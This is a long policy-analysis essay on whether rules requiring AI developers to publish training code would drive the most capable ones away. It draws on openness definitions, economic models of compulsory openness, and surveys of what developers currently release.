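# Open weights, closed training code: would a rule requiring developers to publish training code drive the most capable ones away?

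## What developers can publish, and what a release rule would require

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by passing its input through billions of numbers called weights. During training, software known as training code adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and adapt it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have released some open-weight models, whose weights the public can download. Other models are closed, and people can use them only through the developer's own products or interface. Few developers of either sort publish the training code and data that produced the weights. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 27 open-weight releases and found accessible training code for none.

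Some people want the law, or the bodies that grant funding and labels, to require that missing material for the sake of accountability. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that without the training data and the later training methods, outsiders cannot verify a developer's safety claims or fully understand why a model behaves as it does. Opponents answer that the training pipeline (the code, the data and the choices that make them work together) is a strong developer's main advantage over its rivals. Publishing it gives rivals the means to make the next model, rather than just the finished model they get from published weights. On this view, the developers with the most to lose would leave, close their models or never take part, and the rule would bind only developers whose pipelines nobody wanted to copy.

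How plausible that is depends on what, exactly, a developer would have to hand over.

### From raw text to a released model

Developers train models in stages, and each stage produces files that they can publish or keep private. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, are a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released what every stage produced and described it in *Olmo 3*.

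Developers first gather text, much of it from the web, then remove duplicates and junk and decide how much of each kind of text to use. For Olmo 3, this produced a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a training mix of about 6 trillion. The team released both, along with the programs that did the cleaning. Anyone with the data can search it for personal records or for test questions that later turn up in a benchmark, and can train a new model on it. Someone who has only the preparation code can clean a new crawl of the web in the same way, but can't find out what text the original model was trained on. The name of a source alone is even less useful. As Islam and Zaman point out, a developer who names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has not disclosed which pages it took or what it did to them.

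Published data can also change after training. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) reports that a placeholder later replaced some redacted documents in the dataset for reproducing the smaller Olmo 3 model. The change makes even one of the most open models harder to reproduce exactly.

In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict the data mix and becomes a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. This stage leaves the developer with training code, a recipe, base weights and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) defines training code as the code that sets out the model's architecture and implements the algorithms that adjust its weights. Inference code only runs the finished model, and a developer can share either one without the other. The recipe consists of the choices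 the developer made to get the training code to work well: the data mixture, the order of stages and the settings.

With training code alone, an outsider can read how the training worked, look for mistakes and run the same software on other data. The resulting model may be poor, because the code does not contain the recipe. If the developer also publishes the recipe and the data, the main thing an outsider still needs is computing power. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 47 of them for pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. They add that the timetable mostly reflects applying their best recipe and leaves out any substantial new research, so the estimate excludes the cost of finding that recipe, which a copier would avoid. Bengio and colleagues say that developing a leading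 model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At that scale, the freedom to rerun published code mainly benefits rich competitors and is of little use to a university department.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring ones, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, more likely. This stage uses or produces example sets, preference pairs, practice problems, reward designs and more checkpoints. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to Bengio and colleagues. Reward designs and post-training data are therefore probably among the things a commercial developer least wants to publish.

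Developers can release files from individual stages of post-training. The Swiss project described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) published the preference pairs it used and separate checkpoints for its post-training stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model developed on AMD chips. With files like these, someone outside the project can work out which stage produced a particular behavior, or redo one stage differently without paying for pretraining again.

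Releasing a model's final weights and inference code lets anyone run it on their own machines, test it and fine-tune it (train it a little further for a new purpose). It also lets them remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The weights and inference code are not enough to rebuild the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users need the training code and data to do that.

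Customers of a closed model still see its outputs, and rivals can use these for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Keeping the pipeline secret therefore does not stop every rival from catching up. But distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it cannot directly take rivals past the best models, whereas a published pipeline might help them both catch up and go further.

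Many people who download models care mostly about the weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, found that members know that data and code are missing but still judge openness by what the released files let them do. Training code is most useful to researchers, auditors and rival developers, which is a large part of why the subject is contentious.

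### Where the official definitions draw the line

People have used the word "open" for all of these combinations, and governments have begun to sort them. The most prominent attempt is the G7 (2026) *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, which the group's digital and technology ministers approved in Paris on 29 May 2026. It lists five elements that determine how open a model is: use restrictions, weights, deployment code (usually called inference code), training code and training data. It uses them to define four categories of model, all available free of charge.

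| G7 category | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; then detailed information | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose or place |

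Training code and data are thus what separate Open Source AI from Open Weights AI. The G7 glossary defines training code broadly, including the code that filters the data, the code used for training "with all arguments and settings", the testing code and the code that searches for good settings. This covers much of what engineers would call the recipe. A rule that borrowed this wording would reach well beyond the bare software, whereas a rule that said only "training code" might let a developer publish a generic program and withhold the valuable settings. The glossary does not mention reward design by name, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it is covered.

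The ministers describe their text as a non-binding reference and admit that the typology is not exhaustive. The BigScience research project released its model BLOOM with the weights, data and code, but under a licence that restricts certain uses. A literal reading of the categories oddly puts BLOOM at the bottom, with models whose developers published no training code. In everyday usage, which is looser, a model is "open-weight" if its weights can be downloaded, whatever the licence, and "fully open" if it also comes with the training code and the data, or data others can obtain.

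The ministers built on the Open Source AI Definition. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, adopted it in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights and the complete source code for training and running it. The developer doesn't have to release the training data, but must provide enough information about it for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". This includes a full description of all the data, a list of the public data and where to find it, and a list of the data available from third parties, including for a fee.

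The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives a practical reason for requiring training code, even though nobody ever had to publish a compiler to call a program open source. Compilers are standardised, so a programmer can use any of several. Training code is not standardised, and without it nobody else can take the system in a new direction on equal terms. The volunteers who helped draft the definition also concluded that training and data-processing code mattered more for modifying a system than access to the data.

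That ranking annoyed many people. The security writer Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, called the definition terrible because it allows secret training data. He argued that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed. If he is right, a definition that accepts a description in place of the data lets developers withhold the source code that open source exists to share.

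The reply is that much training data is lawful to use but unlawful to republish. Medical records are an easy case, but ordinary web text is a harder and much bigger one. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum explains that copyright exceptions in the European Union allow developers to copy protected works for text and data mining, subject to conditions, but not to post those works online. A developer could legally train on a public web page but break the law by publishing a dataset that includes it. Using only public-domain works doesn't solve the problem either. The earliest Mickey Mouse, for example, is out of copyright in the United States but still protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty. The Open Source Initiative concludes that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

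This is a good argument about data, although Xu and colleagues did train a model of 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights) using only openly available data. They concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. The argument is much weaker for code. Developers write most of their own training software and generally hold the rights to it, so copyright in other people's books gives them no reason to withhold it. They withhold it out of commercial interest, and sometimes because they worry about misuse.

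The 2024 definition is also somewhat loose about data that a developer could lawfully share. Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's director, told Schneier in the comments that developers must release all of it, but the definition's wording calls for descriptions and lists. The G7 ministers were stricter, as the Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges. They accept information in place of the data only where publication is legally or technically impossible.

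Any such definition must also account for the many developers who start from someone else's weights. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) discusses DR Tulu, a research agent whose makers published their own training pipeline but began from an open-weight model with undisclosed pretraining data, and does not count the result as fully open. A rule that applied the same standard would require such developers to publish material they never had.

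### What the rule is attached to, and who gets to look

A release rule requires a developer to publish training code or data to get something it wants. Under the mildest kind, a developer that refuses loses only the use of a label. The 2024 definition works this way, as does *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which sorts 17 components into three classes and requires training code from the middle class upward. The label can be valuable because the EU's AI Act eases some duties for open-source models, a point the Open Source Initiative stresses to lawmakers in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

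A prize rule pays competition winners only if they publish. A grant rule puts the same condition on research money or computing time. A developer that refuses either condition gives up resources it never had, which a large company can easily forgo. A market-access rule bars developers from selling in a territory unless they publish. A release rule imposed by law is a mandate, and a developer that refuses to comply may lose existing customers. Evidence about one kind of rule is therefore a poor guide to another. If strong teams skip a contest to avoid showing their code, they would not necessarily give up a continent's revenue for the same reason. However, a mandate would apply to companies that never enter contests.

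In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025) propose a licence that fits none of these categories, which programmers would attach to their open-source code. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*, a model trained on that code could count as a derivative work, and its developer would have to keep the model transparent and accessible.

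A rule can require developers to publish to everyone or to disclose to an authority in confidence, and this choice matters as much as the condition. An October 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would have firms disclose to the government. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it would give Washington a closer look at how firms use AI to develop new models.

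Trade secret law protects information that is valuable, not generally known and reasonably guarded. A developer that shows its code to an official under a duty of confidence can keep that protection unless someone leaks the code. Publication ends the protection permanently, even if the rule is later repealed. The benefits rivals get from the published material are called spillovers, and fear of them is the core of the case against public release. Confidential disclosure avoids most spillovers, but it also fails to provide much of what supporters of publication want. An inspector can check whether a developer told the truth, but independent researchers still have no training code to experiment with.

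### What "driven out" could mean

People who warn that a release rule would drive capable developers away may have any of five outcomes in mind.

1. A developer already in a market leaves it. This is the easiest to observe, since customers lose a product.
2. A developer never enters. Its founders pick another country or another business, and there is no event for anyone to record.
3. A developer stays but withholds its best model, offering an older or weaker one where the rule applies.
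4. A developer closes weights that it would otherwise have opened. This only helps the developer if the rule covers open releases and spares closed ones. A mandate on every model sold would remove the escape.
5. A developer publishes a token version: code that runs, without the settings, data mixture or reward design that made the model good.

If a developer responds to the rule by closing its weights, its paying customers may notice nothing, but people who run its models on their own machines will lose access to later ones. A token release of training code would keep open models available but defeat the purpose of the rule.

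Comparing fully open models with open-weight ones is a misleading way to measure the effect of a release rule, because the developers of fully open models chose to publish their training code. Their models are weaker on average, but this may be a selection effect, reflecting which developers chose to publish rather than any tendency of publishing to make models worse or put off the best developers. The Allen Institute and the Swiss universities behind Apertus are research institutions committed to openness, and the Olmo 3 run cost around a hundredth of what a leading model costs. A mandate would apply to companies that have never volunteered their training code, and voluntary releases by others provide no direct evidence of how those companies would react.

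## What economic models predict about compulsory openness

A developer that finds a better way to train models earns most while its rivals are still behind. Suppose, hypothetically, that finding a new training recipe costs $300 million and the resulting model earns $50 million for each month it stays ahead. If the developer keeps the recipe secret and leads for 12 months, it takes in $600 million and makes a $300 million profit. If the law makes it publish its training code and rivals catch up in three months, it takes in $150 million and loses $150 million.

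Rivals may not be able to move that fast. If they have the training code but lack the computing power to use it, the developer's lead might shrink only to nine months, and it would still make $150 million. It breaks even with a six-month lead. The result therefore depends largely on how quickly a rival can turn the published files into a competing model.

That calculation applies to a developer that has not yet looked for the recipe. A developer that has found it has already spent the $300 million. Even with a three-month lead, it would earn $150 million by selling the model, compared with nothing from withdrawing it. A mandate could therefore leave today's products on sale while ending the research that would have led to the next ones.

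Most mandates would cover one territory, which gives the developer another option: it can leave and keep its secret everywhere else. If it stays and publishes, rivals all over the world can read the code. Let V be what the developer would earn in the territory with its pipeline secret, C the earnings it would lose worldwide by publishing, and B anything it gains from publishing, such as outside improvements or easier hiring. Leaving costs V and staying costs C − B, so the developer stays if

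V + B > C.

In the example, ignoring B, if publication cuts the developer's lead from 12 months to three, it costs $450 million out of $600 million. The developer then stays only if the territory supplies more than three quarters of its earnings. If the lead falls only to nine months, publication costs $150 million, and the developer stays if the territory supplies more than a quarter. A bloc that supplied a third of the developer's earnings could enforce the rule in the second case but not in the first. The same condition applies to a label, a prize or a grant, where V is whatever the developer gains by qualifying.

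### Why a chip seller might publish gladly

The example assumes that the developer earns money only from its own model. Some companies earn more when other people train models. Suppose a chipmaker spends the same $300 million on a recipe and gives it away. Customers who want to use the recipe buy extra chips, which bring in $400 million of profit. The chipmaker is $100 million ahead without selling access to any model. It profits from other companies' use of the recipe, which would cause a loss for a pure model developer. A cloud company that rents out computing power is in much the same position.

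Economists call chips and models complements because cheaper models make people want more chips. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) notes that research on ordinary open-source software mostly explains companies' free releases as a way to attract users to a complement that they sell.

Nvidia is the obvious case. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, a securities filing shows that the company plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, partly to keep developers tied to its hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Open Secret*, work on the company's Nemotron models also led to a number format that uses four bits per parameter in training, which is now influencing the design of future Nvidia systems. An investor quoted in NVIDIA's announcement of Nemotron 3 said the models help startups "tap into NVIDIA's massive installed base". These are mostly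 promotional sources, but the incentive is plausible without them. It is weaker for code that runs just as well on a competitor's chips.

Companies with something else to sell were also prominent among the backers of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir among the first signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic had not signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 companies and read the letter as an argument against any government move to ban or limit open-weight models. The letter is weak evidence about a rule requiring developers to publish training code, because it concerns weights and a company could sign it without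 intending to publish any training code.

Habibi's own model adds companies that use AI throughout their products. A firm decides whether to build a better model than the best open one available. If it does, it can open the new model permanently or keep it closed for another period and sell access. Opening the model attracts outside improvements that make the firm's other products better, while selling access brings in money now. A small firm with few products gains little from outside improvements, and a firm that owned nearly every possible application could make the improvements itself. Firms between these extremes are the most likely to open their models. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies are in this middle group, because language models have so many uses.

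The model also predicts that a bigger lead in quality makes closing more attractive, and Habibi's data on major releases are consistent with this. A 10-point advantage over the best open model, on a 100-point scale, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer opened the new model. These are correlations among voluntary releases, and "open" here mostly means open weights, but they are still relevant to which developers would object most to a mandate. A developer with a large lead has the most to lose from publication, and a specialist laboratory that depends on selling access has no chip or cloud business to make up the loss.

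In Habibi's model, small and large firms may both find it worthwhile to develop a new open model when the best existing one is mediocre, but probably only large firms do when it is good. Habibi does not model a mandate, but the result suggests that if a mandate kept good models and recipes constantly available, small developers might stop training their own models before large ones did.

### A mandate that makes the developer raise its price

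*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) directly models a mandate that requires full openness but leaves the developer free to set its price.

The main players are an incumbent developer, a rival that arrives later (the entrant), and a deployer, a company that adapts someone else's model into an application. Events run over two periods.

1. The incumbent sets a licence fee w₁, which can be high or low, and a level of openness η₁, anywhere from zero to a fixed maximum.
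2. The deployer decides how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better application, and people use it more.
3. In the second period the entrant offers its own model at the low fee. The deployer picks one of the two models and adapts it.

Adapting the model in the first period costs the deployer cQ₁²/(1 + η₁), where c is a constant, so openness makes the work cheaper. If r is the deployer's revenue per unit of use, its most profitable effort is

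Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(r − w₁)/2c.

A lower fee or a more open model therefore leads to more adaptation and more use.

Two kinds of knowledge carry over to the second period. The deployer has learned the quirks of the incumbent's model, which divides the cost of continuing with it by 1 + kQ₁. The number k measures how strongly experience helps. Meanwhile, the material that the incumbent published helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model, and divides that cost by 1 + η₁. In the second period both developers end up charging the low fee and opening fully, since there is no third period to worry about. The deployer therefore stays with the incumbent if

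kQ₁ ≥ η₁,

that is, if its private experience is worth at least as much as the public spillover. The incumbent can meet this condition by publishing less or by charging less, because a low fee encourages use and use builds experience. It can also give up on the second period. Xu and colleagues name the resulting strategies Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The last column below uses the numbers from one of their illustrations.

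| Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Model used in period 2 | Best for the incumbent when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | High | Full | Entrant's | k is at most 0.192 |
| Defend | High | Restricted, to keep the deployer | Incumbent's | k is between 0.192 and 0.237 |
| Dominate | Low | Restricted, but less than under Defend | Incumbent's | k is between 0.237 and 0.267 |

Suppose the law requires full openness from the start. Xu and colleagues study the range of k in which the incumbent always loses its customer under full openness, even if it charges the low fee. The incumbent therefore has no reason to invest in keeping the customer, so it charges the high fee in the first period, which is Harvest. In the baseline model, the mandate makes the incumbent raise its fee but never makes it leave the market. Xu and colleagues state that Harvest "does not imply that the incumbent exits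 the market".

The mandate changes nothing for an incumbent that would have chosen Harvest. It raises total welfare (the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users) if the incumbent would have chosen Defend, because the fees stay the same and adaptation gets cheaper. The trouble comes with Dominate, where the law replaces a cheap, fairly open model with an expensive, fully open one. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when the loss in the first period exceeds the gain from easier adaptation in the second. In symbols, it occurs when

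max(k₂, k₃) < k < K,

where k₂ is the point at which the incumbent starts to prefer Dominate, k₃ is the point at which Dominate and Harvest give equal welfare, and K is the top of the range studied.

The trap appears in the same illustration when k = 0.26. Without the mandate, the incumbent charges 0.5 and chooses an openness of 1.41 out of a possible 1.5. Under the mandate, openness rises only slightly, to 1.5, but the incumbent raises its fee to 2.5 and the deployer's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period effort rises from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare falls by about 3 percent, and the incumbent's profit falls from 9.5 to 7.8. With these numbers, the trap exists only for k between about 0.257 and 0.267, less than 4 percent of the range studied. The trap therefore needs fairly particular conditions, though that percentage isn't a probability, because nobody has measured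 k.

The welfare loss also disappears under modest changes to the model's assumptions. The baseline assumes that nothing the deployer learns from using the incumbent's model is useful with any other. When Xu and colleagues let some of that experience transfer, the incumbent finds the deployer harder to keep and has less reason to offer the low fee. In their illustration, a transfer coefficient of about 0.005 removes the loss, although k itself runs up to 0.267. The loss also disappears if published material helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model at most two thirds as much as the baseline assumes. Companies such as Cursor, whose coding tool combines models from several developers, probably learn a lot that applies to more than one model. The openness trap is therefore more useful as a warning about how developers might respond to a mandate than as a forecast of harm.

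### Who enters when the incumbent must publish

The baseline model assumes that the entrant joins the market. An extension adds a fixed cost of entry, so the incumbent can also use secrecy to keep the entrant out. If that cost is moderate, the incumbent can limit what it publishes just enough to make entry unprofitable, then charge the high fee in the second period without a competitor, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Exclude. A full-openness mandate prevents this, because the published material makes the entrant's model attractive enough to cover the cost of entry. In the illustration, the mandate raises welfare throughout this middle range of entry costs, even after subtracting what the entrant spends.

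At low entry costs, the incumbent keeps the entrant out by offering the deployer a better deal. A mandate can still backfire here, because it may prompt the same rise in the fee and also lead the entrant to spend money on joining. At high entry costs, nobody enters anyway, and the incumbent is willing to be fully open. A rule can therefore bring a developer into the market in this extension, but the incumbent still has no option to leave, so the extension can't be used to judge whether a rule could drive a developer out.

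The larger omission is that Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed. They analyse only models of similar capability and leave research spending for future work, which is a serious limitation for a debate about the most capable developers. Their openness index combines access to weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, and the spillover from openness reduces the deployer's cost of adapting a rival model. Training code and recipes would also help the rival build a better model, but the paper treats the cost of building one as a separate matter.

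Suppose the incumbent in the k = 0.26 illustration must pay to develop its model before the first period begins. If the cost is below 7.8, it builds the model with or without the mandate, and if the cost is above 9.5, it builds it in neither case. Between those figures, it builds the model only if there is no mandate, so the economic model that predicted a price rise now predicts that the mandate would keep the developer from entering at all. This range would be wider if publication also helped the entrant improve its model and take customers sooner.

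### Paying to stay closed

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does let the developer leave. In it, a regulator defines "open source" and imposes extra costs on AI models that don't meet the definition, much as the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements. A company with a general-purpose model, the generalist, decides how open to make it. A second company, the specialist, then adapts the model for a particular field, and the two share the revenue.

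Openness runs from 0, which means no release, to 1, which means that everything is public and free of restrictions. The regulator sets a threshold θ. A generalist that releases a model below the threshold pays a penalty p. Opening the model reduces what the generalist can charge for access and adds the cost of documenting and releasing it safely. In return the generalist gains some reputation, and users take over part of the cost of running the model. It prefers meeting the threshold to staying almost fully closed when

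p ≥ θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

Here δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, and α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work. The reputational gain is ε, and c is the cost of running the model, both per unit of performance. The penalty needed to make developers comply is therefore larger for a stricter definition (a higher θ) and for a more capable model. If everything inside the brackets stays the same, a model that performs ten times as well needs a penalty ten times as large.

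When the penalty is too small, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty. Qiu and colleagues point out that raising the threshold then gives the regulator more to check without giving the public any more openness. They suggest scaling penalties to features such as a model's performance, so that the developers of the best models cannot treat them as an ordinary business expense. But if the penalty and the threshold are both too high, the generalist withdraws its model.

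In one set of results for models with low initial performance, some combinations of threshold and penalty leave both companies better off than no regulation would. The specialist can do much more with an open model, total revenue rises, and the rule shifts the bargain over that revenue in the generalist's favor. With a stronger model, a higher threshold helps the specialist at the generalist's expense. A definition that benefits the developer of a mediocre model can therefore cost the developer of an excellent one a lot of money, which is roughly what opponents of a mandate expect.

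In these results, developers can either open the model or pay. A mandate would remove the option to pay. Qiu and colleagues do not report that case separately, but their formulas cover it. For a fully open model, the generalist's payoff reduces to εα₁ − α₀, its reputational gain minus the cost of release. With the values from one of their illustrations (ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01), this is negative for any model whose initial performance is above about 0.09. Their three examples have initial performances of 0.5, 1 and 5, so all three developers would withdraw under a strict mandate for full openness.

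This dramatic prediction comes almost entirely from two assumptions, that the generalist earns nothing from a fully open model except reputation and that the cost of releasing a model grows in proportion to its performance. The first assumption fails for a chipmaker, which can earn more than reputation from an open model. The second is questionable for training code. A developer may worry more about publishing the code of a powerful model, but preparing the files for a model that is ten times as good need not cost ten times as much.

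The setup also includes only one generalist, so no rival developer can copy anything. The generalist's loss comes from being unable to charge for access, whereas opponents of a release rule worry mainly about spillovers. Qiu and colleagues also assume that the generalist has already paid to bring its model to its initial performance. Their model can therefore predict that a company will withdraw a finished product, but not whether the company would have built it.

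### Bostrom's earlier analysis

The decision to build was central to an earlier, informal paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It defined openness as promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. That is closer to publishing training code than the openness in either of the later formal models.

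Bostrom distinguishes a developer's own decision to be open from a general rule that pushes every developer toward openness. If one laboratory chooses openness, the others keep their usual reasons to invest, and progress probably speeds up. But Bostrom also cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, for some parameter values, free innovations crowd out so much commercial research that growth slows. A general rule also reduces every developer's reward for finding something new. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have argued that temporary monopoly profits, though bad for current customers, pay for later inventions. A rule against secrecy could cut those profits and the research they fund.

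Bostrom thinks several incentives to innovate would survive. Copying takes time, so the originator keeps a brief lead even after publishing. Companies do research partly to maintain the expertise they need to understand and use other people's research. Some own complementary assets that let them profit from an invention even if competitors copy it, as when a mining company invents a better way to extract ore and uses it on its own deposits. Talented researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so secretive employers may find it harder to hire them.

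A general rule would also give each developer access to everyone else's work. In the invented example, a three-month lead brings in $150 million and the recipe costs $300 million. If reading rivals' published pipelines cut the cost of finding the next recipe to $100 million, the developer would make a $50 million profit. This benefit disappears if the rule doesn't cover the strongest rivals. Bostrom did not quantify these effects and concluded that a rule's overall effect on technical progress was ambiguous.

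Bostrom's second argument was about the race between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, the main differences left are computing power and data, and more developers end up close to the front. Bostrom treats this chiefly as a safety problem, because a developer with a small lead cannot easily pause to test its system. It also matters commercially to developers deciding whether to leave, because a rule that makes software common property makes hardware more valuable. Developers with enormous computing clusters may keep a lead that smaller ones lose.

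In 2017 the leading companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. Since then, as Habibi notes, the success of large language models has led some of them to restrict and sell access. The money to be made from closed models evidently outweighed the wish to attract researchers. The later formal work also adds responses that Bostrom did not explore, such as a higher fee, a partly open model or a penalty paid to stay closed. But the models of Xu and Qiu and their colleagues gained that precision by leaving out research spending, which Bostrom thought a rule might reduce, so they do not resolve the ambiguity. Evidence from fields where governments have already made companies disclose information is more helpful.

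### The assumptions that decide whether a model predicts exit

None of these models uses measurements of what a real training pipeline is worth to a rival. Their predictions about exit follow from choices that the modellers made at the start:

- **Whether leaving is an option.** In Xu and colleagues' baseline the incumbent always stays, so a mandate can only change its price and its customers. In Qiu and colleagues' model it may withdraw, and with harsh enough rules it does.
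- **When the developer pays for its research.** A company with a finished model will accept a much lower return than one deciding whether to start. A model that begins after the research is over will miss developers that never enter.
- **What rivals can do with the published material.** Exit is more likely if training code lets them build an equally good model within weeks. It is less likely if they also need scarce chips, private data or experienced staff.
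- **What else the developer sells.** Income from chips, cloud services or other products can make up for a lost lead. A model in which all income comes from access to a closed system will predict exit sooner.
- **How much business the rule controls.** A developer can abandon a small market and keep its secret, but a rule that covers most of its customers leaves it little to gain by going. A penalty it can afford gives it a way to stay without publishing.
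- **Whether competitors must publish too.** If they must, each developer loses some of its own lead but can learn from the others. If the rule binds only some of them, those developers bear the cost while their rivals get the material for free.

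## What developers publish when they are free to choose

A developer that publishes its training code today gets little for it beyond a label. V in the inequality above is therefore close to zero, so the developer publishes only if the benefits of openness (B) exceed what it loses to rivals (C). None of the economic models could measure either quantity, but developers' choices show which they think is larger.

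### How often training code comes out

Nearly all developers act as if C were bigger. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* covers 95 notable models released in 2025. Developers withheld the training code of 80 and released it under open-source terms for four. The other 11 had restrictive terms or an unknown status. As recently as 2020, the withheld and open-source groups were about the same size. The four open-source releases may not be fully open models, because the count ignores data.

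The sample is a snapshot from 12 February 2026 and comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that picks models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations. It counts models rather than developers, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95, so three companies' policies account for nearly half the sample. It also includes many closed models, and it would be odd for a company to withhold its weights but publish the code that produced them. Developers that let anyone download their weights are more relevant here.

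RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, a post from a firm of software industry analysts, applies the G7's categories to 68 leading models and finds 28 closed. The other 40 have downloadable weights, half under open-source licences and half under licences that restrict use. None has full training code, but that result depends partly on which models RedMonk considered. It left out Olmo and Pythia, a model family from the non-profit EleutherAI, because it did not find them competitive, although both come with weights, code and data. So none of the models RedMonk judged competitive was fully open, but the survey can't show whether openness made Olmo and Pythia less competitive.

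Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of 16 notable open releases included the information about training data that the Open Source AI Definition requires. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long supported open source, checked the releases in August 2026.

IBM may be an exception on code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that only IBM had released code that third parties could use to train and run its model. RedMonk disagrees, saying that IBM documented its methods in detail but released no training code. They may have looked at different models, or differed on whether to count a general training library, which would let outsiders train a similar model but isn't the program that IBM itself ran. Either way, IBM was working on a much smaller scale than the leading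 developers. It told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, including data processing and experiments.

The Transparency Index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but much of that fall could come from changes in the test. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, changed 36 and left only nine unchanged. They deliberately made some indicators harder to meet, and they added Chinese companies for the first time. Seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score higher.

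Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only two. The revised test applied to all three, so it probably doesn't explain all of Meta's drop.

In 2025, the average company satisfied about nine of the 34 indicators on data, computing power, code and methods, which include the inputs that a release rule would cover. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each satisfied at most three. The most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, also disclosed little besides their weights. They averaged 30 out of 100 on the whole index, compared with 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs.

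Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are secretive because copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and because they may regard their spending on computing power as a competitive advantage. But IBM satisfied all 34 of those indicators, which suggests that a company's own priorities matter a great deal. The index excludes universities and non-profits, and Nvidia declined to take part, so the averages omit some of the most open developers.

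### Companies that open one model and close another

The same company often makes different choices for different models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone could download and run under a permissive licence, but it did not publish the training code or data. Two days later it launched GPT-5, its best model, which it kept closed and charged for.

Meta has moved furthest toward closed releases, and no release rule prompted any of its choices. In 2022 it published the training code for a language model called OPT-175B, along with the engineers' logbook, and gave the weights to researchers who applied. With the later Llama models it offered the weights to almost everyone but held back more of the pipeline. RedMonk notes that Meta released scripts for fine-tuning Llama but not the code that trained it. In 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

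DeepSeek has published more of its code than most developers. According to RedMonk, it has released reinforcement learning code and distillation scripts, but not its full pipeline. In early 2025 it also released several internal engineering tools, including a file system and software for moving data between chips. These tools can make another developer's training run cheaper or faster. They don't reveal the data mixture or most of the settings, so outsiders who wanted to reproduce its R1 reasoning model had to work those out themselves.

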